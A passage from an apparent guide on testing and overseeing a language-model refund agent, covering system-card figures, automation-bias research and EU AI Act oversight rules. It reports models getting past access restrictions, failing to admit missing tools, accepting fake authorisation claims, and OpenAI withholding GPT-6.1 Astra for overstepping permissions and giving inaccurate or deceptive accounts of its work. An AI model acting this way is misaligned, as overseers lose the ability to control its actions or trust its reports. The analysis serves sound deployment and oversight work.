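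| Mythos 5.1, acting without a required approval | "Slightly more willing" than Opus 5 | Enforce approvals in other software |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, languages | "Output quality varies by language", and two multilingual benchmarks | Test each language its customers use |

The first two rows are the most useful because they show which repair to make. The 19% rate comes from mostly low-stakes situations, without the safeguards OpenAI adds around the model, so it probably overstates how often Astra would get past a restriction in a finished product. The rate is still a good reason not to rely on an "access denied" message to stop Astra.

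Comparisons with an older model are harder to use. OpenAI writes that when a search tool was unavailable, the previous model failed to admit it ten times as often as Astra. The text gives no absolute rates, though a chart accompanies it, so the rate could have fallen from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. Of the two new rates, only 5% would be a serious problem for the retailer. OpenAI ran this test without the developer instructions its own products include to discourage deception. A company that builds on the model directly has to supply such instructions itself, so it shouldn't assume that its agent will admit such failures as often as ChatGPT does.

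OpenAI tested Astra for factual errors on conversations in which users had reported a mistake by an earlier model. It rightly warns against reading the results as error rates in ordinary use, since these conversations were chosen for being difficult. Deployers are therefore left without an error rate for ordinary use.

Anthropic's net score looks more precise than it is. The benchmark, AA-Omniscience, asks factual questions on 41 topics, counts the correct answers, subtracts the incorrect ones and gives nothing for declining to answer. If c is the share of correct answers and w the share of wrong ones, then

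c − w = 0.57 and c + w ≤ 1, so w ≤ 0.215

A model that scores 0.57 could therefore be wrong on none of the questions or on more than a fifth of them. Anthropic shows the breakdown in a chart and adds that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. The breakdown is more useful to a deployer than the score, because a wrong answer may do more harm than no answer.

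News coverage can leave out the breakdown. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Google's model in its headline as the least likely to hallucinate (make things up). This is because the model came first on a newer version of this test, scoring 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. If the scoring works the same way, up to 23% of its answers could have been wrong. A model can also raise such a score by knowing more facts, without getting better at recognising what it doesn't know.

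Anthropic's card also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5, at least when asked to do something harmful. The customer who writes that staff have already verified their refund claim is using a similar tactic. But the finding comes from an automated audit that scores behaviour on a scale up to 10, and a difference in scores can't be converted into a number of refunds. The retailer would have to run its own attack test, and could use the card to help decide what to include.

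Cards change after publication. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original tests. A hospital that saved the card on release day would have had the wrong figures. Anyone who copies a number from a card into a limitation statement should therefore record the date and check the card's change log from time to time.

### How common such disclosure is

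Many companies publish less than OpenAI and Anthropic. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, from training data to the effects of use. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and assessed some companies for the first time. A high score also doesn't mean that a company describes its model's limitations usefully, because companies earn points for disclosing things that a refund clerk will never need, such as how much computing power they used.

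*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the retailer's concerns because it covers products that take actions. Of the 30 agents, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about outside testing. These figures measure only disclosure, because a company may have tested its agent and kept the results private. A deployer can't tell from outside whether that happened, but it can ask for the results before signing a contract and treat a refusal as a reason to test more itself.

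The instructions for use that suppliers write for deployers, which the law requires for some systems, are meant to explain what the model cannot do. For a refund agent, they should cover the kinds of request the supplier tested, the kinds it left out, the settings it used, such as a confirmation policy, and what a reviewer has to check. The person who reads them is usually the one who installs the software, so the information about what to check can easily fail to reach the reviewer.

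### What people think models know

Users need to be told what a model cannot do because they are bad at guessing where it fails. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers to exam and trivia questions, with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident but did not make the answers more accurate.

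*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people generalise from one of a model's answers to another. In nearly 19,000 examples across 79 tasks, people saw whether a model had got one question right and predicted how it would do on a different one. When mistakes were serious, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to use them for. People expect somebody who solves a hard problem to manage an easy one, and language models don't reliably meet that expectation. A clerk who sees the refund model resolve a long complaint about three faulty items may well assume that it can add up a payment made partly by gift card.

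Both experiments used models that are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't necessarily help, because the more often a model is right, the more reason people have to expect it to be right everywhere.

### Disclaimers and hedged wording

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) is the most direct test of warnings. The study gave 400 people logic questions from a law school admission test, and pictures in which to estimate a quantity. Participants answered, saw advice from a language model, and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, some saw the uncertain parts highlighted, and others saw advice that did not state its answer outright. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, presumably because people also rejected more good advice. In some conditions, people became more confident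 after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

For the retailer, a general increase in caution is nearly useless, because 98% of the proposals are right. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (Khati, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on programmers' trust in language models, treats both too little trust and too much as failures. It also notes that the field has no standard way of measuring trust, so studies may be measuring different things.

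Hedged wording did better in an experiment reported in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The 404 participants answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine whose answers sometimes expressed doubt. When the doubt was in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with the answers less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Even with the first-person wording, people still relied on some wrong answers.

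Unlike a disclaimer, which is the same on every answer, a hedge gives the reader information about a particular answer. That probably explains part of the difference, though the two experiments also used different tasks. Hedging can therefore help only if the model hedges on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If the refund model wrote "I'm not sure" on every proposal, the clerk would soon ignore it, and if it did so only on long messages, the clerk would check the wrong cases.

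### Confidence and explanations beside each answer

Showing users a model's confidence makes their decisions more accurate only if they have information the model lacks. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people guess whether a person's income was above $50,000, with a prediction from a model. People who saw the model's confidence followed its prediction more when confidence was high and less when it was low, as they should. But their final answers were no more accurate, because they had little information that the model lacked. Explaining the prediction did not help people judge when to trust it.

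The refund clerk has extra information, the original order record, so displayed confidence might help more here than it did with incomes. The retailer would first have to show that low confidence goes with errors on its own requests. On the customer-service benchmark described earlier, most agents' confidence predicted their failures no better than chance.

An easy alternative is to have the model label each answer. *Broken Clocks and Generative Models*, an undated article from the time of GPT-4 by the research company Galois, describes instructions that made ChatGPT mark its answers as "confident" or "unverified". In one example, it reasonably marked an incomplete answer as unverified. The article warns that nothing stops a model from labelling nonsense as confident, and that anyone who uses such labels must check them statistically on their own task. For the refund model, the labels would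 be useful only if the "unverified" proposals had a higher error rate than the rest.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a model's help. Explanations increased their reliance on the model's answers, whether those were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Sources give the reader something to check that the model did not write, as the order record does for the clerk. The model's justification of its own refund proposal is more likely to persuade the clerk than to help them.

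### Training on examples of failure

Showing people failures seems to work better than telling them that failures happen. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a system that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the system make wrong diagnoses during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who did not. Their checks were still incomplete, and the researchers concluded that such training reduces the risk but does not remove it.

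The experiment included only 24 people and ended soon after the training. The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues also seemed to lose their extra care quickly. The effect of showing a clerk examples for one morning at the start of the job is therefore unlikely to last until spring. The retailer can use its seeded errors as further examples if it immediately shows clerks which ones they missed.

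### A limitation statement for the refund clerk

"The assistant can make mistakes" is true of every proposal and so doesn't help the clerk choose between them. With the results of the acceptance test, and some invented details about what the errors look like, the retailer could write this instead:

> When a customer paid partly with a gift card, about 3 in 10 of the assistant's proposals are wrong. It usually leaves out the gift-card part, so the refund is too small, but its explanation still reads normally. You can check for this by comparing the amount with "total paid" in the order record, not with the assistant's summary. On other orders, about 1 proposal in 190 is wrong, and we have found no pattern. We have not tested messages in languages other than English. This notice applies to the model version and instructions in use since 2 November and expires on 28 February, or sooner if either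 changes.

The type of case comes first because the clerk has to recognise it. Clerks can identify "orders partly paid for with a gift card" from the payment record, but they would disagree about which orders count as "complicated".

The statement should give the frequency of errors as a number. If the retailer tested 500 gift-card orders and found errors in 150, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 34%, so "about 3 in 10" is accurate enough. The statement should also give the much lower error rate for other orders, because without it the clerk may conclude that those orders are safe.

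Developers' documents seem to omit a description of how the failure looks more often than any other part, but there are exceptions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of expert teams who used its newest model on biology problems. The model cited literature that was only shallowly relevant and overestimated how new a minor variation was. A biologist who reads that knows what to look for, although the quoted passage doesn't give a failure rate.

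The statement must tell the clerk to check something that the clerk can see and the model did not write. A statement that ends with "please review carefully" leaves the clerk to work out how to check, which the programmers who missed silent defects failed to do.

The statement has an expiry date because models change quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from four companies between 9 and 18 November, and the supplier of the refund software may want to switch to one of them. Fixing the version helps for a while. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude Fable 5.2 available until at least 9 November 2027, so a retailer that used it could rely on the same version for a year. The expiry date also forces somebody to review the statement if the refund policy or the customers change but the model doesn't.

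The retailer can show the first paragraph only on gift-card orders, since ordinary software can recognise them. Three in ten of the proposals on the 500 gift-card orders are wrong, compared with one in 50 of all 10,000 proposals, so the clerk would have more reason to keep reading a warning limited to gift-card orders than a general warning on every proposal. The other two paragraphs can go in the training material and on a help page.

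No experiment described here tested a statement this specific against a general disclaimer, so the retailer should test it by comparing the clerk's catch rate on seeded errors before and after adding it. The statement might even cause the clerk to miss more errors overall. Suppose the clerk used to catch 135 of the 150 gift-card errors and 25 of the other 50, missing 40 in total. With the statement, the clerk catches 141 gift-card errors but relaxes on everything else and catches only 15 of the others, missing 44. The retailer would see this only if it seeded both kinds of error and counted them separately.

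The clerk's statement doesn't help the customer much. Liao and Wortman Vaughan observe that people affected by a system may need information about it to understand their options for recourse. A customer whose refund looks too small needs to know that a model proposed the amount, how to ask for a person to check it again, and the deadline for asking. If gift-card refunds are usually wrong in the same direction, asking customers in the refund email to check the amount could also catch errors the clerk missed.

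### Whether listing weaknesses helps attackers

A fraudster who got hold of the statement would learn that the model struggles with gift-card orders. The retailer should assume that outsiders may read the statement, just as they may read the model's prompt.

How much this helps a fraudster depends on the weakness. The gift-card error usually makes the refund too small, which nobody can use to steal money. If it made refunds too large, the retailer could first use ordinary software to cap each refund at the price paid, and then disclose the error. If an attacker can exploit a weakness and the retailer can't contain it, that is a reason to take the function away from the model. Hiding the weakness from the clerk would mean that the only person in a position to notice the problem wouldn't know to look for it.

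Suppose, though, that the statement raises the clerk's catch rate from 80% to 90%, preventing 20 wrong decisions a month, but then leaks, and fraudsters start sending false claims that the model gets wrong nine times in ten. If the clerk catches 80% of those errors, 18 in every 100 false claims get through. If all wrong decisions are equally harmful, the statement does more good than harm as long as it attracts fewer than about 111 false claims a month. A retailer that expected more would have to restrict the statement or repair the weakness first.

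Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can easily find weaknesses by trial and error, while a clerk learns about them only from the retailer. The objection is right about some details. The exact words of a prompt injection that still works, or the amount below which nobody asks for a photograph, would help a fraudster a great deal and a clerk hardly at all. The clerk needs to know that a customer's message may claim that staff have approved the refund, and that the claim can be checked in the order record. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly publish how often attacks succeed and in what setting. This shows deployers what to defend without giving anyone a working attack.

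## What the law requires before use

For some systems, the law requires providers to tell people what the model cannot do. Most duties in the European Union's 2024 AI Act apply to systems it classes as "high-risk". Providers of these systems will have to test them, give deployers the results and design them so that people can oversee them. An amendment of July 2026 postponed these duties, and they will probably never apply to the refund function. They are still the fullest legal account of what somebody must know about a system before using it.

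### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws cover. It can also be high-risk because of its purpose. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* lists the areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

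Putting a person in the loop does not take a system off this list. Mondaq reports that the Commission, in its draft guidelines of May 2026, reasons that a person's involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose or area of use. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having that oversight cannot exempt a system from the category. A company also cannot avoid the category by dividing the work among several agents, because the draft guidelines treat agents that jointly influence a decision as one system.

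A person's role does matter in the exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm. One of its conditions covers a system that is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the exception a gap in protection. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify, no authority checks that judgment before launch, and the criteria set no standard for the human decision-maker. A system meant only to support that person may still lead them to rely on it too much.

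A deployer can also become a provider. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose tool to build an agent for sifting CVs. As a provider, the company has to assess the agent's risks, write its technical documentation, declare that it conforms to the Act and register it, all before use.

### Evidence about the system

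*Article 13*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, requires a high-risk system to come with instructions for use. The instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that a deployer can expect, and any known circumstances that could change those levels. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system works for particular groups of people. A line such as "AI can make mistakes" would not be enough. If the refund model were high-risk, its supplier would have to disclose the 2% error rate and what happens with gift-card orders.

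*Article 15*, in the Commission's text, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life, but gives no figures. The system must withstand outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance, including through poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but its general wording seems broad enough to cover it.

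Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. A refund model that learned from a careless clerk's approvals would have this problem.

### A person who can use the evidence

*Article 14*, in the Commission's text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

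- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The list doesn't require a person to approve each output, so having someone on the loop could be enough. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, but police, migration and border authorities are exempt where the law considers the requirement disproportionate.

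*Article 26*, in the Commission's text, requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must keep the system logs it controls for at least six months and tell employees before it uses such a system at work. It must also tell people when the system makes or assists in decisions about them. "Support" could well include enough time to do the job, but the article sets no minimum time.

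The Act requires both human oversight and evidence about the system itself. Article 14 states that oversight serves to prevent or minimise risks, "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements". Those other requirements include accuracy and security under Article 15. A provider can't skip Article 15 by pointing to a human reviewer, and even a very accurate system still needs oversight.

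The word "appropriate" leaves some room for lower accuracy when a person reviews the system's output. A provider might argue that 98% accuracy is appropriate with a reviewer but too low without one. To support that argument, the provider would also need evidence of how many errors the reviewer catches.

### Dates, guidelines and standards

The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of purposes, and from 2 August 2028 to products and safety components. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set these dates and entered into force on 27 July 2026. Systems on the list would otherwise have had to comply by 2 August 2026. The Omnibus attributes the change to delays in writing standards and setting up national authorities.

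A high-risk system already in use before the rules start to apply to it has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore launch a CV-sifting tool in November 2027 and avoid the new duties as long as it did not significantly change the design. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying language model would count as a significant change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

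Certain deployers of high-risk systems will have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, reports that the Commission is seeking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. As of that issue, the duty was still due to start on 2 December 2027, as in the July timetable.

Much of the guidance is unfinished. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, state that they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter, expected the final version by the end of 2026. The Omnibus also calls for guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which would cover all four articles described here. Some national bodies have issued their own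 guidance, including AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, which offers a guide to Article 14.

European standards bodies are writing technical standards too. Following them will be voluntary, but a provider that does will be legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. In May 2026, according to Data Protection Report, drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management were open for public comment, and most others were still in preparation. Until the standards are ready, a provider has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy and "effective" oversight mean.

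### Why the duty on automation bias is hard to enforce

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe that no earlier EU law explicitly named any. They found nothing in the Act's drafting history that explains the choice. Their main criticisms are that the Act's duty concerning automation bias falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the parties that should bear it, and that a breach is very hard to prove.

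Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace, where the deployer controls the workload, training and working conditions. If a retailer gives its clerk twenty seconds per case, the software company's instructions will not make up for the lack of time.

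Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers share the duty. Article 26 requires competence, training and support, and they think it makes sense to read those words in light of Article 14. This interpretation is plausible, but a deployer could dispute it because Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier reject another reading that providers may adopt, in which adding a notice about automation bias to the manual fulfils the duty. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so a warning that changes nothing isn't enough. The experiments on disclaimers described earlier suggest that their concern is justified. Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise awareness as a goal. A lighter workload might reduce the bias without making anybody more aware of it, and a reviewer who is fully aware of it might still approve everything.

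The duty could even encourage the opposite mistake, where reviewers reject too many good outputs, because a provider that wants to look compliant might design a screen that casts doubt on every output. This would harm the deployer and the people affected by the outputs.

Proving a breach is difficult because a single bad decision rarely shows bias. A clerk who approves one wrong refusal may have been biased or may have misread the order. Psychologists establish a bias from many decisions, usually in an experiment, but re-enacting a workplace for a court would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers were told and when they made each decision. For example, a log of 400 approvals in an hour, or nine seconds each, would be evidence of bias.

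It can also be unclear what the right decision was. Researchers give the example of a hiring system whose provider treats a result as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the result fails the provider's test. The employer may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such statistics. Without agreement on the right decision, one cannot show that the reviewer was led away from it.

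*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise finds it difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when a reviewer understands a system's limitations well enough. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should require providers, and ideally deployers, to keep up with research on how people work with AI. They think that testing each oversight arrangement for bias might be a "gold standard", but doubt that legislators would require something so expensive for every high-risk system.

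Testing this may cost little when the work is repetitive and the answers can be checked. Suppose the retailer takes 200 past requests on which the model was wrong and has clerks decide a random 100 without seeing the model's proposal. They get 10 wrong. On the other 100, they see the proposal and approve it 40 times. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the proposals must be influencing the clerks. This test wouldn't work for hiring, where the right answer is disputed, but it would work for many of the routine tasks organisations give to language models.

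### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions about people that are based "solely" on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

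Under non-binding guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having somebody click "approve". Oversight should be meaningful, and done by somebody who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put a similar test into law, under which a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it.

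The Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. The lender made the final decision on a loan, but the court held that the score could be an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling as applying whenever the automated output was decisive, even if the person responsible had real power to depart from it. They conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. By contrast, an earlier joint opinion by the EU's data protection bodies suggested that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22 of the GDPR.

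SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, so it is less clear how the ruling applies when a retailer's clerk uses the retailer's own model. The EDPS advises treating a system as automated when staff rely on it heavily, but this doesn't settle the question because the EDPS expressly says it is not offering a legal interpretation.

The retailer can better judge whether the refund clerk's involvement is meaningful by looking at the time spent on each case, whether the clerk sees the customer's original message, and how many deliberately planted errors the clerk stops. The clerk's approval rate can't show this. The retailer would struggle to call a review meaningful if it took twenty seconds and caught 15% of errors.

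According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, and the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them after the AI Omnibus took effect.

### Rules in the United States

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. The rules are stricter for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies must test such a system and assess its impact before they deploy it. They must also monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. As in the AI Act, testing and oversight are separate requirements. Agencies' chief AI officers can grant waivers,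 and the memorandum places no duties on private companies that use AI for themselves.

California passed a law in September 2026 that bars employers from using AI alone to dismiss workers. It covers employees, so it does not apply to a customer's refund.

Medical devices have a much older practice of validation before use. Since February 2026, the quality rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the law requires the manufacturer to validate the design before releasing the device to customers, by showing that it meets the needs of its intended use.

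The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors, which is not binding, also recommends testing the people who will use the system. At least 15 representative users from each distinct user group carry out the critical tasks with the finished design under realistic conditions. A mistake that one user in ten makes has a 79% chance of appearing at least once in a test with 15 people, but the chance falls to 26% for a mistake that one user in fifty makes. Such a test can expose a confusing screen, but it is too small to measure how often users catch the model's errors.

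### Which rules reach the refund function

The retailer charges in pounds, but suppose that it also sells to customers in Ireland, so that EU law applies to those sales.

| Rule | Status | Does it reach the refund function? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26 | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Probably not, since refunds are not among the high-risk purposes |
| AI Act, Article 4, on staff knowledge of AI | Binding now | Yes |
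| AI Act, Article 50, on telling people they are dealing with AI | Binding since 2 August 2026 | Yes, if the model communicates with customers directly |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding now | Possibly |
| Commission's draft guidelines | Guidance | Only as help in classifying the system |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Binding on federal agencies | No |
| California's law on dismissals | Binding on employers it covers | No |
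| FDA quality rules | Binding on device manufacturers | No |

Article 4 of the EU AI Act used to require companies to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Under the Digital Omnibus, companies only have to take measures to support that knowledge. They could sensibly comply by giving a clerk a statement of the model's limitations and training on past failures.

The European Commission explains that Article 50 requires providers to design their systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI. If the refund model writes to a customer to ask for a photograph, the customer has to know that the message comes from AI. Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, a retailer that commissions its own refund system and runs it under its own name is the provider, so it can't leave this duty to the company that made the model.

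Article 22 of the GDPR is the most difficult to apply. A late refund of £30 is hardly a significant effect for most people, but refusing money a customer is legally owed might count as a legal effect. If Article 22 applies, the retailer would struggle to argue that automation is necessary for the contract, since clerks used to decide refunds without it. The safest course is to make the clerk's review meaningful and give every customer an easy way to have a person reconsider a refusal.

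The high-risk rules could apply if the retailer made a small change and also used the same language model to read the clerks' decisions and rate their performance. Evaluating workers is a high-risk purpose, and by adapting a general-purpose tool for it, the retailer could become the provider of a high-risk system. Under the Act, it would then owe the clerks much more than it owes its customers, including a warning before the system goes into use.

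## Deciding whether to deploy, running a trial and stopping

The retailer now has results from an acceptance test, an attack test and a test of its clerk. Whoever decides whether to deploy the model needs these results in one place, next to the limits the retailer set before seeing them. Someone else may need the same record a year later to find out why the model went live.

### The evidence file

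Zhao proposes keeping a decision record for each service. It links a claim about how often the service fails to the observations behind it, names the version tested, gives a review date and lists the changes that call for a new test. A good record lets another assessor reconstruct the same claim. Zhao's record covers only reliability, so the retailer has to add its evidence about attacks and about the clerk. Each claim also needs an owner, a named person who must renew the evidence or withdraw the claim. Part of the file might look like this, with some invented details:

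| Claim | Evidence | Threshold | Owner | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model gets at most 2% of proposals wrong | 20 errors in 1,000 requests, upper bound 2.9% | Upper bound of 2% | Head of customer service | 28 February, or when the model, its instructions or the refund policy changes |
| The clerk stops at least 90% of wrong proposals | 80 of 100 seeded errors, range 71–87% | Range entirely above 90% | Clerks' manager | When the screen, the workload or the model changes |
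| No message can cause a refund above the price paid | Payment cap in ordinary software, no successes in the attack test | No successes | Head of security | When the model gets a new tool, permission or source of text |
| Staff can take all the work back | One-day rehearsal | No customer waits more than three extra days | Operations manager | When the number of trained staff falls |

The first two claims miss their thresholds. On the best estimates, 40 wrong decisions a month would get through, which is twice the limit. With the less favourable end of each range, the figure is 10,000 × 0.029 × 0.29, or about 84. That is probably too pessimistic, because both estimates would have to be off in the unfavourable direction.

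A longer test might still support the first claim. But the clerk's whole range lies below 90%, so the retailer would do better to change the clerk's job than to extend the test.

The retailer could have a good reason to raise the limit, since clerks working alone get about 300 requests wrong. But a manager who sees an estimate of 40 may also be tempted to decide that 40 was acceptable all along. If the retailer raises the limit, the file should show the old limit, the new one, who changed it and why.

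### Deploy, narrow, advise or refuse

The retailer can deploy the refund function as planned if every claim meets its threshold. Otherwise it can narrow the function, use the model only for advice, or not deploy it.

Narrowing the model's function by giving gift-card orders back to staff may not reduce the number of errors that get through, even though those orders account for 150 of the 200 errors. Suppose the clerk catches 90% of gift-card errors and 50% of the others. If the model handles every order, 15 gift-card errors and 25 others get through, for a total of 40. If staff decide the 500 gift-card orders themselves and get 3% wrong, they also make 15 errors, so the total is still 40.

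The retailer would do better to have ordinary software calculate the amount on gift-card orders. If that corrected 140 of the 150 gift-card errors, 60 errors would remain in total, and the clerk would have to stop two in three instead of nine in ten. A clerk who stopped only half would still let 30 through, so the retailer would have to allow more time per case or improve the screen, then repeat the test with seeded errors.

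A robotics example from Samani and Atkeson shows how much a model's role can matter. The COCO-TAMP system used a language model's knowledge of where people keep household objects to guide a robot's search. When a conventional statistical method combined this knowledge with the robot's observations, average planning and execution time in simulation fell by 62.7%. A variant in which the language model itself updated the estimates of object locations failed in three of five trials with randomly placed objects.

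Samani and Atkeson list several ways to rely on a model less without dropping it. The retailer could send some requests to staff, ask the model only about cases that simple rules don't settle, or check more proposals before they take effect. It could also restrict the model's choices. For example, a model that may only propose paying or passing the case on can't propose a wrongful refusal. Each change requires something else to rely on, whether another program or a member of staff with time to spare.

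A model used only for advice might find the relevant paragraph of the refund policy and leave the decision to the clerk. Neubauer and colleagues come close to this recommendation in their review of language models in heating and cooling. They classed three of their 66 studies as suitable for near-term use and the other 63 as research only. None reported sustained use in a working building. The reviewers still think some limited roles deserve trials, such as tidying up inconsistent sensor names and answering operators' questions from manuals.

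A model's advice can become the decision if staff only have time to follow it. A clerk with five minutes for each request can weigh the advice, but a clerk with one minute would have to follow it.

The retailer should refuse to deploy the model if a failure would do serious harm that the retailer can neither contain nor reverse, or if nobody can produce the evidence it needs. But if it refuses, the clerks' 300 errors a month will continue. The retailer loses very little by refusing the language model if a simpler program can do the work.

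### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was meant for ChatGPT and Codex, and for long tasks with little human involvement. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, in internal tests the model used external tools when that was unsafe, gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and sometimes carried on without asking permission.

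The model had improved in other respects, such as being less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task becomes hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

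These faults undermine human review, because a person can't approve an action the agent never asks about or judge finished work from a false account of it. An agent that gives up too easily mostly wastes time, but one that persists beyond its authority can do damage, so it was reasonable to give the second fault more weight than the improvement in the first.

The reports do not give failure rates or OpenAI's threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was. A company with a narrow use for the model might have used it safely by withholding permissions. But OpenAI was deciding for everyone who would use the model in ChatGPT and Codex, and could not assume that they would all withhold permissions.

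OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months later and days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A published threshold would have made it easier to dismiss the suspicion that OpenAI lowered its standard to compete, though the timing doesn't show that it did.

According to OpenAI's system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, though most alignment results were similar. OpenAI withheld one model partly because of how it described its work, and released another with a disclosed weakness in the same area. Without figures for how often each model misreports its work, nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether those decisions were consistent.

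### Running in parallel

Once a retailer has narrowed the function enough to meet its limits on past requests, it can try the model on new requests without letting it affect anybody. Staff decide each refund as before, without seeing the model's proposal, and the software stores the proposal to compare with their decision.

Old records used to test a model may already contain the answer. A parallel run avoids this problem because the answer doesn't exist yet when the model makes its proposal. The run also includes this month's products, missing photographs and database failures, which a tidy set of past cases may leave out.

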